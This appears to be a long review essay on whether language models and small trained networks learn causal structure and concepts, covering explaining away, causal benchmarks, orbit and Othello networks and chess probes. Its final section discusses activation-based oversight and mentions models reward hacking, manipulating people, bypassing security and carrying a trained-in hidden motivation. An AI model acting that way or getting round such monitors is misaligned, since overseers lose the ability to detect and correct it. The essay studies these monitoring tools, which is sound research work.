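These results settle one part of the dispute by showing that predicting text is enough for a model to learn categories nobody has named and use them to guess new facts. But the training text left open why bisder and ruper had so much in common. They could have been species with a common ancestor or products of the same factory. A tree of shared properties fits both explanations, but changing the factory could affect bisder and ruper only if they were made there.

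The same gap appears if someone gives a property to one species on purpose. In the disease model with b = 0.1 and t = 0.5, infecting a predator leaves its prey's chance of being ill at the usual 10%, while finding a predator already ill raises that chance to 38%. For a gene, suppose an ancestor has it with probability 0.1 and each of two living species matches the ancestor 90% of the time. Each species then has an 18% chance of having the gene. Finding the gene in one species raises the other's chance to 50%, but inserting it there leaves the other's chance at 18%.

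| Species with the property | Species in question | If the first is found to have it | If someone gives it to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey with a disease | Its predator | 55% | 55% |
| Predator with a disease | Its prey | 38% | 10% |
| Species with a gene | A related species | 50% | 18% |

A model that only follows similarity should treat the last two columns alike. The studies of models described here do not test this or compare diseases with genes. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a word like "daxable" refers to a biological property.

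Shafto and colleagues' unnamed animals would suit such a comparison. The prompt would list which animals eat which and which are related, then ask about a disease or a gene. A simple score is the difference between the two directions for diseases, minus the same difference for genes:

direction score = (prey to predator − predator to prey, for a disease) − (the same, for a gene)

In Shafto and colleagues' first experiment, people's ratings differed between the two directions by 5.09 − 4.42 = 0.67 points for diseases and 3.16 − 3.24 = −0.08 points for genes, a gap of 0.75 points on the 7-point scale. The gap would be 0 for a model that used one fixed set of similarities for every property, or for one that compared animals by diet for diseases and by ancestry for genes but ignored who eats whom. Either model's ratings would still look sensible, so the two directions need separate questions.

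The researchers would also have to check that the model could answer questions about the food web. In an earlier study by Shafto and John Coley, fishermen inferred that diseases would spread along the food chain but undergraduates did not, probably because the students did not know which sea creatures eat which. A model could fail for the same reason.

A model could still score highly by relying on a remembered sentence about diseases moving up the food chain. To rule this out, the prompt could describe an invented parasite that lives in a predator's teeth and infects prey that survive being bitten. A model that applied this description would infer more strongly from predator to prey, while one that relied on the remembered sentence would still favour inferences from prey to predator.

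## Reasoning from causes that are stated

A model applying a description of an invented parasite has to use causal relations it has just read. Researchers have tested this ability by telling people and models what causes what, then asking what else is likely to be true. Most of these tests use two causes that share an effect, because a reasoner who relies on association gets that case wrong in a recognisable way.

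### Two causes of one effect

Imagine a lamp with two worn switches, either of which can light it. Each switch is on half the time, regardless of the other. A switch that is on lights the lamp with probability 0.8, and nothing else lights it. The causal graph is:

first switch → lamp ← second switch

| Switches on | How often | Chance that the lamp is lit | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 96% | 24% |
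| First only | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Second only | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Neither | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Before someone looks at the lamp, the first switch has a 50% chance of being on, whether or not the second is on. The lamp is lit in 64 of 100 cases, and the first switch is on in 44 of those 64. Someone who sees the light should be 69% confident that the first switch is on. If they then learn that the second switch is off, the probability rises to 100%. If they learn instead that it is on, the probability falls to 24 ÷ 44, or 55%, because the second switch may account for the light. This drop in the probability of one cause when another turns out to be present is called explaining away.

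Both switches tend to be on when the lamp is lit, so a reasoner who only expects associated things to occur together would take the second switch as a sign that the first is on. The correct inference depends on the direction of the arrows. Suppose instead that one switch is on half the time and, when on, lights each of two lamps with probability 0.8. Each lamp is lit 40% of the time, and seeing one lit raises the other's chance to 80%, since the switch must be on. But someone who already knows that the switch is on learns nothing about one lamp from the other. Learning the state of the middle variable therefore makes its two causes dependent, but makes its two effects independent.

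Experimenters describe unfamiliar causes in words and show no examples, so that nobody can answer from remembered frequencies. Rehder's study of invented animals used this method.

### People and four early models

*Failures of explaining away and screening off* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2017) compared how people reason about causes they have read about and causes they have observed in data. In one part, 48 students at New York University read about three variables from economics, sociology or meteorology. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. Other students read that urbanisation caused low mobility, so that existing opinions about cities would tend to cancel out. A diagram of the causes stayed on the screen while the students answered eleven questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

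The stories gave no probabilities, so no single number was correct. But if either cause can produce the effect independently, the causes should be independent at first and explain each other away once the effect is known. Researchers measure the second pattern as a difference:

explaining away = P(cause | effect, other cause absent) − P(cause | effect, other cause present)

This is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 for the lamp and was about 0.1 for the students. The students also judged one cause more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. Both errors are common. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) reports that people tend to explain away less than the causal structure predicts. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports that people treat independent events as related regardless of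 how they learn about the causes.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave the same stories and questions to four language models. All four judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present, but they differed on the two harder patterns.

| | Explaining away | Independence of the causes | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
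| People | Weak | One cause made the other seem more likely | |
| GPT-4o | Strongest | One cause made the other seem slightly less likely | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Stronger than people | Closest to independent | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | Larger error than people's | 0.46 |
| Gemini-Pro | None | Larger error than people's | 0.37 |

Learning of one cause raised GPT-3.5's and Gemini-Pro's estimates of the other even when the effect was known, as association would predict. This doesn't prove that they lacked a causal graph. In 2020, Zachary Davis and Rehder proposed that people reason with a causal graph but consider too few possibilities. In their account, people start from a state in which everything is present or everything is absent, think of a few variations, and answer, so the causes seem to go together more than they should. Dettki and colleagues found that adding this process to a causal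 model improved its fit to the answers of people and of every language model except GPT-4o.

The models also relied on more than the stories. The researchers estimated how strong each student and model took the two causes to be. For the average student, the two strengths differed by 0.12, and for the models by at least 0.45. Nothing in the prompt made one cause stronger, so the models probably drew on what they had learned about economies, societies and weather.

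### Newer models and unmentioned causes

Later models usually avoid both errors. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) tested more than twenty models, some at several settings. Of the 30 sets of answers, 27 showed explaining away, and 24 showed more of it than the students' answers did. Eight models violated independence when they had to answer immediately. OpenAI's o3 treated the causes as completely independent. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the tests and again found that most models explained away more, and treated the causes as independent more often, than people did.

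The right amount of explaining away depends on what else could produce the effect, so more is not always better. Suppose that each cause is present half the time and, when present, produces the effect half the time, while unmentioned causes produce it 30% of the time. Given the effect, the probability of one cause is then 0.68 when the other is absent and 0.56 when the other is present. The difference of 0.12 is close to what the students showed. Social mobility has many causes, so the students may have been sensible to explain away so little. Unmentioned causes of this kind don't justify their other error, because they don't make the two stated causes depend on each other.

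Most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only causes of the effect. Dettki and colleagues measured this by subtracting the estimated chance that the effect occurs without either cause from the average estimated strength of the two causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to the maximum of 1, while people scored lower than most models. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider other causes, so it wasn't wrong to consider them or to ignore them. But a model that habitually ignores unmentioned causes could be overconfident when reasoning about a real patient or economy.

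The answers are also consistent with one another. Dettki's study fitted a small causal model to ten of an answerer's eleven judgements and used it to predict the eleventh. These predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in people's answers and up to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is stronger evidence of causal reasoning than explaining away alone, because answers produced by a separate trick for each question would be unlikely to imply the same causal strengths. But it is evidence only about answers, and the language model might store the causes in some other form.

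### Distraction and reasoning in steps

To test how much these results depend on familiar content, Dettki and colleagues replaced names such as "urbanisation" with random strings of ten characters. In other versions, they inserted irrelevant text, either filler based on mock Latin or sentences from a different story, such as a remark about society in a question about weather. They ran every combination of these changes twice, once asking the model for a number immediately and once asking it to think step by step first.

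When irrelevant text was added, many models explained away less and violated independence more often, though still less often than people did without the added text. Reasoning in steps largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was much more erratic when it had to answer immediately. In Dettki's study, its answers to the original stories correlated with people's at 0.34 without reasoning and 0.85 with it.

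Reasoning in steps did not help every model. It slightly reduced explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, which already did it well, and made Claude 3.5 Haiku's violations of independence worse. No people answered the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so we don't know whether people would have done better on them than the models. All of these studies used a single causal graph.

### A causal model in the prompt and one in a concept

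These results are good evidence that most recent models can use a causal graph they are given, but much weaker evidence that a model's concept of a skunk contains one. No model has a concept of "u8jzPde0Ig", yet Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons about variables with random names like this much as it reasons about urbanisation. The tests therefore measure an ability to read causal sentences and apply them, which a person can also do in a first lecture on an unfamiliar disease.

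*Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that a model has internalised a causal structure, "at least behaviorally", if it can work out what would follow from a changed premise. This is a reasonable standard for performance, but it does not distinguish a graph the model has just read from one it already had.

To test the concept, an experimenter has to leave the graph out. In the forest of skunks and raccoons, an animal may have stripes because it is a skunk or because someone painted it. Suppose that someone paints stripes on one animal in ten, chosen at random. A striped animal then has an 83% chance of being a skunk. The chance falls to 50% if we learn that the animal was painted and rises to 90% if we learn that it wasn't. Someone who isn't persuaded by the dyed raccoon's stripe that it is a skunk is explaining the stripe away in the same manner. But nobody tells them that dye colours fur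 without changing an animal's kind, so they have to supply that part of the graph themselves.

The distinction matters less for a model that reasons before it answers. Such a model could recall and write down that an animal's kind produces its markings, then use that sentence as it would use one from an experimenter. Its answer would be as good as if the graph were part of its concept. But it would first have to recognise that the question was about causes, and a model that answers at once may not get the chance.

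### When the stated causes contradict common knowledge

Another way to check that a model uses the causes in the prompt is to state causes that conflict with what it learned in training. CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions from causal graphs and probabilities. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the prompt gives both the graph and the probabilities, so CLadder tests how well a model does causal calculations. Some versions use invented words, and others use graphs that contradict common sense.

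In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when allowed to reason, correctly answered 95.2% of the questions whose graphs contradicted common sense and 94.7% of a new set with ordinary graphs. Common knowledge evidently did not mislead it. But Clarke and colleagues argue that high scores on CLadder are not evidence of causal reasoning, because the questions contain shortcuts.

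Many questions in CLadder, for example, give the chance of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether imposing the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer to these questions, though it would fail for a drug that doctors give mainly to patients with natural resistance. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, got 87% of all the questions right from features such as the question's length, its first few numbers and the presence of certain words. Deleting the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

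The models may have used the graph when they had it, even though they lost little without it. Without a graph, comparing the two numbers is a sensible guess, and the random forest's score shows how often such guesses succeed. Questions about what would have happened otherwise, in a system where the causes determine their effects with certainty, are more informative. The random forest got 49% of these right, no better than chance. GPT-5.5 got 70% when it answered at once and 94% when it could reason first. Reasoning from the stated causes would explain this more simply, though GPT-5.5 may instead have learned some subtler pattern from published CLadder questions.

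However, Clarke and colleagues also tested GPT models on CounterBench, which has similar questions about what would have happened otherwise. In an example printed in *FLEx* (2026), Blorn causes Fizo, either of them causes Plim, and Plim leads through a chain of causes to Jext. The question is whether Jext would have occurred without Fizo, given that Plim occurred. The correct answer is yes, because Blorn must have occurred and can cause Plim by itself. One model replied that Fizo would still occur because Blorn causes it. It failed to delete the arrow from Blorn to Fizo, which an intervention on Fizo requires. It also concluded that Jext would occur, but then gave "no" as its final answer.

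Clarke and colleagues tested GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on CounterBench, with and without reasoning, and every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. They conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise. They may be right, but it would be odd for GPT-5.5 to score 94% on CLadder and 50% on a similar set of questions. A fault in the questions, the answer key or the scoring could also give every model about the same score, so the result needs checking.

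Familiar names do influence models that have to answer immediately. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced names such as "smoking" in CLadder questions with symbols such as X₁, without changing the graph or numbers. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average. The loss was greatest on subjects that people have strong causal beliefs about, such as vaccines. Models lost almost no accuracy on questions that already used invented words. Part of the original score therefore came from knowledge about the subject. However, the models could not work through the calculation before answering, so the test is a poor guide to models that reason.

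A model can also answer wrongly after processing the relevant information correctly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that when the evidence in a prompt contradicted common sense, the direction of causation recovered from the model's activations still matched the evidence, but the model's yes-or-no answer was weak or misleading. The activation direction that carried this information did not control the final answer, so the model had encoded what the prompt implied without fully using it.

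### When the prompt leaves the causes out

Yu and Zhou also replaced the nouns in two sets of everyday causal questions that supply no graph. The average accuracy of the nine larger models fell by 29.6 points on one set and 18.0 on the other. They take this as further evidence that models rely on words rather than causal structure. But in everyday questions, readers often need the nouns to know which causes are at work. However well they understand causes, they can't predict whether X₁ survived falling on X₂ unless they know that X₁ is a glass and X₂ is a pillow.

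Other tests keep the ordinary words and make the model find the causes itself. In *METER* (2026), models answer questions about a passage of text. Gemini 3 Pro identified causes with 93.5% accuracy, close to the human average of 95.8%. Questions about what would have happened otherwise were harder. People averaged 91.0% on these, compared with 72.5% for Qwen3-Next-Thinking, a model trained to reason, and 66.3% for a version without that training.

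*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models 220 open questions about the long chain of events that would follow a change, in subjects from science to history and society. Graders turn each answer into a graph of events and mechanisms, then score its causal links and explanation. The best of six leading models scored 64.6%, which measures the quality of its answers rather than the share it got right. The researchers found answers that left out links or drifted from the changed premise.

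Questions with a measured answer are easier to score. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about 40 real policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had measured. Some of these effects are surprising. For example, when nurseries fined parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine replaced a moral duty with a price. In eight of the surprising cases, the model had to say whether something increased, decreased or did not change significantly, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

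| | Accuracy on the eight surprising cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2% |

These figures are averages over five ways of asking, one of which included a false claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. With that claim, the models' average accuracy on the surprising cases was 41.6%, compared with 70.0% for a plain question and 83.8% when they were asked to reason step by step. The 13.8-point gain from step-by-step reasoning was about half the gain on unsurprising cases, a difference He attributes to reasoning that starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it. Averaged over all five ways of asking, however, the models did no worse on surprising cases than on obvious ones.

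GPT-5.2's success shows that a model can give a correct but counterintuitive causal answer without a graph in the prompt. But He chose well-known studies that were probably in the models' training data, so GPT-5.2 may have recalled the findings. He argues against this because accuracy did not rise with a study's citation count. That is weak evidence with only 40 prominent studies, since even the least cited could have appeared many times in the training data. Testing models on a policy whose effects researchers had measured but not yet published would separate reasoning from recall.

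## Accurate prediction without the underlying mechanism

Nobody knows everything in a large language model's training data, so a correct answer about nursery fines could always be memorized. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks from scratch on simulated data. They wrote the simulation, so they know the mechanism behind the data and can look for it in the network. In some of these studies, networks predicted almost perfectly but failed at new tasks that depended on the same mechanism.

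### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that the ellipses do not, such as how a planet would move after a collision.

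In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns the Newtonian laws that explain them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

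They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task, to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. Next, they fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled the law of gravity. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance.

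The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. For our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. In the larger test, they gave the network two true forces from every system it had to extend. A simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law from the same examples, so a learner with the right variables had enough examples.

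### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail to predict forces for a reason specific to that task, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in some ways rather than others. The probe measures how a network generalises from a few examples. Despite its name, it does not read the network's activations.

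One of their cases is a walker on a line with five positions. The network learns to predict sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay", always starting from position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Make 100 small datasets. For each one, give every position on the line a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences according to where they end.
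2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each dataset.
3. Give all the copies the same held-out sequences and record the labels they predict.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of held-out sequences, averaged over all the copies.

The comparison produces two scores:

respecting state = how often predictions match for two sequences in the same state

distinguishing state = how often predictions differ for two sequences in different states

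The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They do not measure accuracy, because a small dataset may not determine the right answer. For example, if no labelled sequence ended at position 4, either label for that position would fit the data. A network that had learned the positions would still give the same label to every sequence ending there.

An orbit's state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are random weighted sums of these. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

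### What an Othello network treats as one kind

The researchers also tested networks trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. The table compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The untrained networks had no training on moves before they learned the small datasets.

| | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
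|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer's top-ranked Othello move was legal 99.9% of the time. But training on moves did not make the model better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the model worse at telling different boards apart.

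The transformer was worse at distinguishing different boards that allow exactly the same moves, with a score of 0.46, than boards that allow different moves, with a score of 0.63. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed the right moves. Training a network to predict moves rewards it for identifying legal moves, so it had partly learned to treat boards with the same legal moves as one kind.

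The network could have learned a lot about the board despite its low scores. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to say which player had more pieces, the one trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. The inductive bias probe is a harsher test because it labels boards at random. Two boards that differ by one piece can have opposite labels, so a network loses points for treating them as similar, even though doing so is sensible.

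### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, similar to how a language model treats words. Each token starts with a random list of numbers, so neighbouring intervals are at first no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which intervals are close together.

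The network learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that the direction in the tokens' vectors that best matched the true coordinate accounted for 86% of the variation. Plotted along such directions, the points of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Calculating a distance, and therefore a force, requires a more accurate map. The network's accurate predictions suggest that it also held finer information about position in some less direct form, which Liu and colleagues do not rule out.

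In experiments with simple waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens D:

share of variation missed ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

With 10,000 training tokens, the formula gives about 1% for 128 intervals and 13% for 1,024. Doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

A network can avoid the problem by receiving the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit this buildup by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added small random errors to the past positions during training,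 while keeping the correct next position as the target. This taught the network to recover from its own errors. With the right amount of added error, it predicted orbits better than the best network with tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

Better prediction did not lead the network to represent Newton's forces. Whether it represented them depended on how many recent positions it could use. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity an ordinary probe could recover from the network's activations.

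| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. With two, it can estimate how fast the planet is moving, but it also needs to know how gravity will bend the path:

next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration × (time step)²

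The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that sees only two positions has good reason to calculate it.

All these networks were transformers trained only to predict positions, so the failure came from the design that Vafa and colleagues used. It does not show that transformers, or networks trained on prediction, cannot represent forces. But Liu and colleagues chose to give the network two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. A scientist studying an unknown mechanism would not know what to choose, and prediction error would have been a poor guide, since the networks given more positions predicted the distant future more accurately.

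Nothing disturbed the planets in the training data, so the data did not favour computing forces over computing ellipses. For the same reason, the theorem that robust agents must learn a causal model does not apply to these networks. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

Liu and colleagues also used a simpler simulation, in which every star had the same mass. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's speed but not the mass of its star, so a network would need at least a third position if the stars' masses differed, as they did in the original study. Liu and colleagues also only read the forces with probes, and did not check whether the network would use them in a new task.

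### Readable forces that fine-tuning removes

A probe can recover forces from a network that fails to use them. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the original orbit experiment, with tokens and a long context, in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. In unfamiliar solar systems, the forces recovered by an ordinary probe on the unaltered network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After fine-tuning on forces, the network's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05.

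Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge that the network already had. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and fitting this narrow data made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the deeper layers. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, a probe estimated energies from a network that predicted badly, and its average error was 140%. With fine-tuning the error was 18%, presumably because the network learned the task from the fine-tuning that was meant to test it.

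This is a serious problem for any test that changes the network it is meant to measure. But a correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the distance r alone has a correlation of −0.96 with 1 ÷ r². A network that represents only distance could therefore seem to represent force. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe contained a 1 ÷ r² term, but also a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass.

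A network can also hold knowledge outside the part meant to hold it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that control simple simulated devices, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Each agent has a component that predicts the results of its actions. Some agents earned high rewards even though this component's predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. When the researchers made one such agent plan with this component alone, its rewards dropped sharply on two of the three devices. Its other components, which estimate rewards and choose actions, had been compensating for the errors.

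### Human concepts in a chess network

Chess players have named many of the patterns that matter in the game, though it has no hidden law like gravity. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for six of these concepts in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. One concept was the knight outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where pawns protect a knight.

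The researchers trained three kinds of probe to distinguish positions with a concept from positions without it. Guessing would be right half the time. In the early layers, the best kind was right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%.

Another 240 positions come from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. The network plays this version much worse than standard chess. The table shows the accuracy of the best kind of probe after training on standard chess.

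| | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10% to 20% and take it as evidence that the network memorised patterns. Their detailed results show a smaller drop of between 1 and 12 percentage points, averaging about 8 across the three kinds of probe. Chess960 positions may also be harder to classify. Even when trained on them, the best kind of probe was right only 66% to 76% of the time, though it had few training examples.

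They interpret the decline in deeper layers as a drift from human concepts towards alien ones. But deeper layers have to produce a move, so they may simply drop information that the network has already used. For example, whether a file is open depends only on where the pieces stand, and the early layers are close to a plain description of the board. To decide between these explanations, researchers could alter a concept in the early layers and see whether the network chooses a different move.

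### Comparable tests on language models

These specialised networks show that a network can predict accurately without learning the mechanism or using it elsewhere. They cannot show how often this happens in large language models, which learn from far more varied text. A language model's training text also includes Newton's law and many accounts of its use, whereas the orbit network was trained only on positions.

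A model that has learned a law may still fail to apply it where it is relevant. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet around its sun, with ten true force values, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Someone who realises that the values are gravitational forces can calculate the rest from just one, because gravity weakens with the square of distance. In the printed example, the value is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 27.0, so at 25.6 it should be 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0 ÷ 25.6)², or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

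*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used structures no model could have read about. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and showed models a long random walk from square to square. In four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the words' activations came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring squares close together. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to another word. On a grid of sixteen squares, the open models were right at most about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty.

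GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. The Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly once the prompt described the grid.

Better prompts can help a model use such a map. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples from other grids, with different words on the squares, before the new grid in the prompt. This improved the predictions of all nine models in their main comparison. A probe could read the new grid equally well with or without the examples. But erasing the map from the activations worsened predictions more when the prompt included examples, which is evidence that the models were relying on the map more. They still used it only in part, and some of the improvement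 came from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely words.

A grid, however, is a fixed arrangement and involves no causes. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) came closer to the orbit experiments by using 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion, some containing invisible particles. Models designed experiments in each world, then had to explain its law and write a program that implemented it. In May 2026, the strongest of eleven leading models passed in only half of the worlds, and consistently failed in those that required uncovering something hidden. Unlike the orbit network, these models could intervene, so their failures reflect the difficulty of discovering a new law more than what they had learned from prediction.

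## What oversight through concepts requires

Oversight through concepts means reading from a model's activations whether it represents something as true, deceptive or harmful, and acting on the reading. For example, a developer might block an answer that the model represents as false, or alert a person when a reading for deception is high. The networks that predicted orbits without computing forces suggest a risk that a reading can be accurate in familiar cases but depend on something other than the concept it is named after.

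Developers mostly oversee language models by reading what they write, including their reasoning before an answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team expects reading model outputs to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors have to rely more on activations.

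### Tools for reading concepts

Probes are the simplest tool. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, such as true and false statements. A probe takes so little compute to run that a developer can use it on every conversation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as by cheating on a test.

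A concept bottleneck model first scores the input on a list of concepts chosen by researchers, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then computes the answer from those scores alone. A person can correct a score and see how the answer changes. But if the scores are graded, the network can use small differences in them to pass on information that the concepts' names don't describe.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabeled activations and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from such a dictionary. People or models then name the features, usually by looking at the passages that activate them most. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used such features to flag training transcripts with unusually high activations. Some of these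 transcripts showed the model manipulating people or bypassing security. A feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words like "dishonest" as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This example alone doesn't show whether the feature tracks wrongdoing or just the vocabulary people use for it.

Researchers can also look for concepts in a network's individual neurons, without training anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

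A newer method translates activations into text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured how much of the variation in the activations survives this round trip:

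share preserved = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

Their autoencoders preserved 60% to 80%. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions can help an investigator. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, then had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

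However, the descriptions can be wrong. When a text is about a dynasty, the description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring words. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes and check them by other methods.

In May 2026, the method took too much compute for large-scale monitoring because it produced hundreds of tokens for each activation. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

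### When truth and compliance disagree

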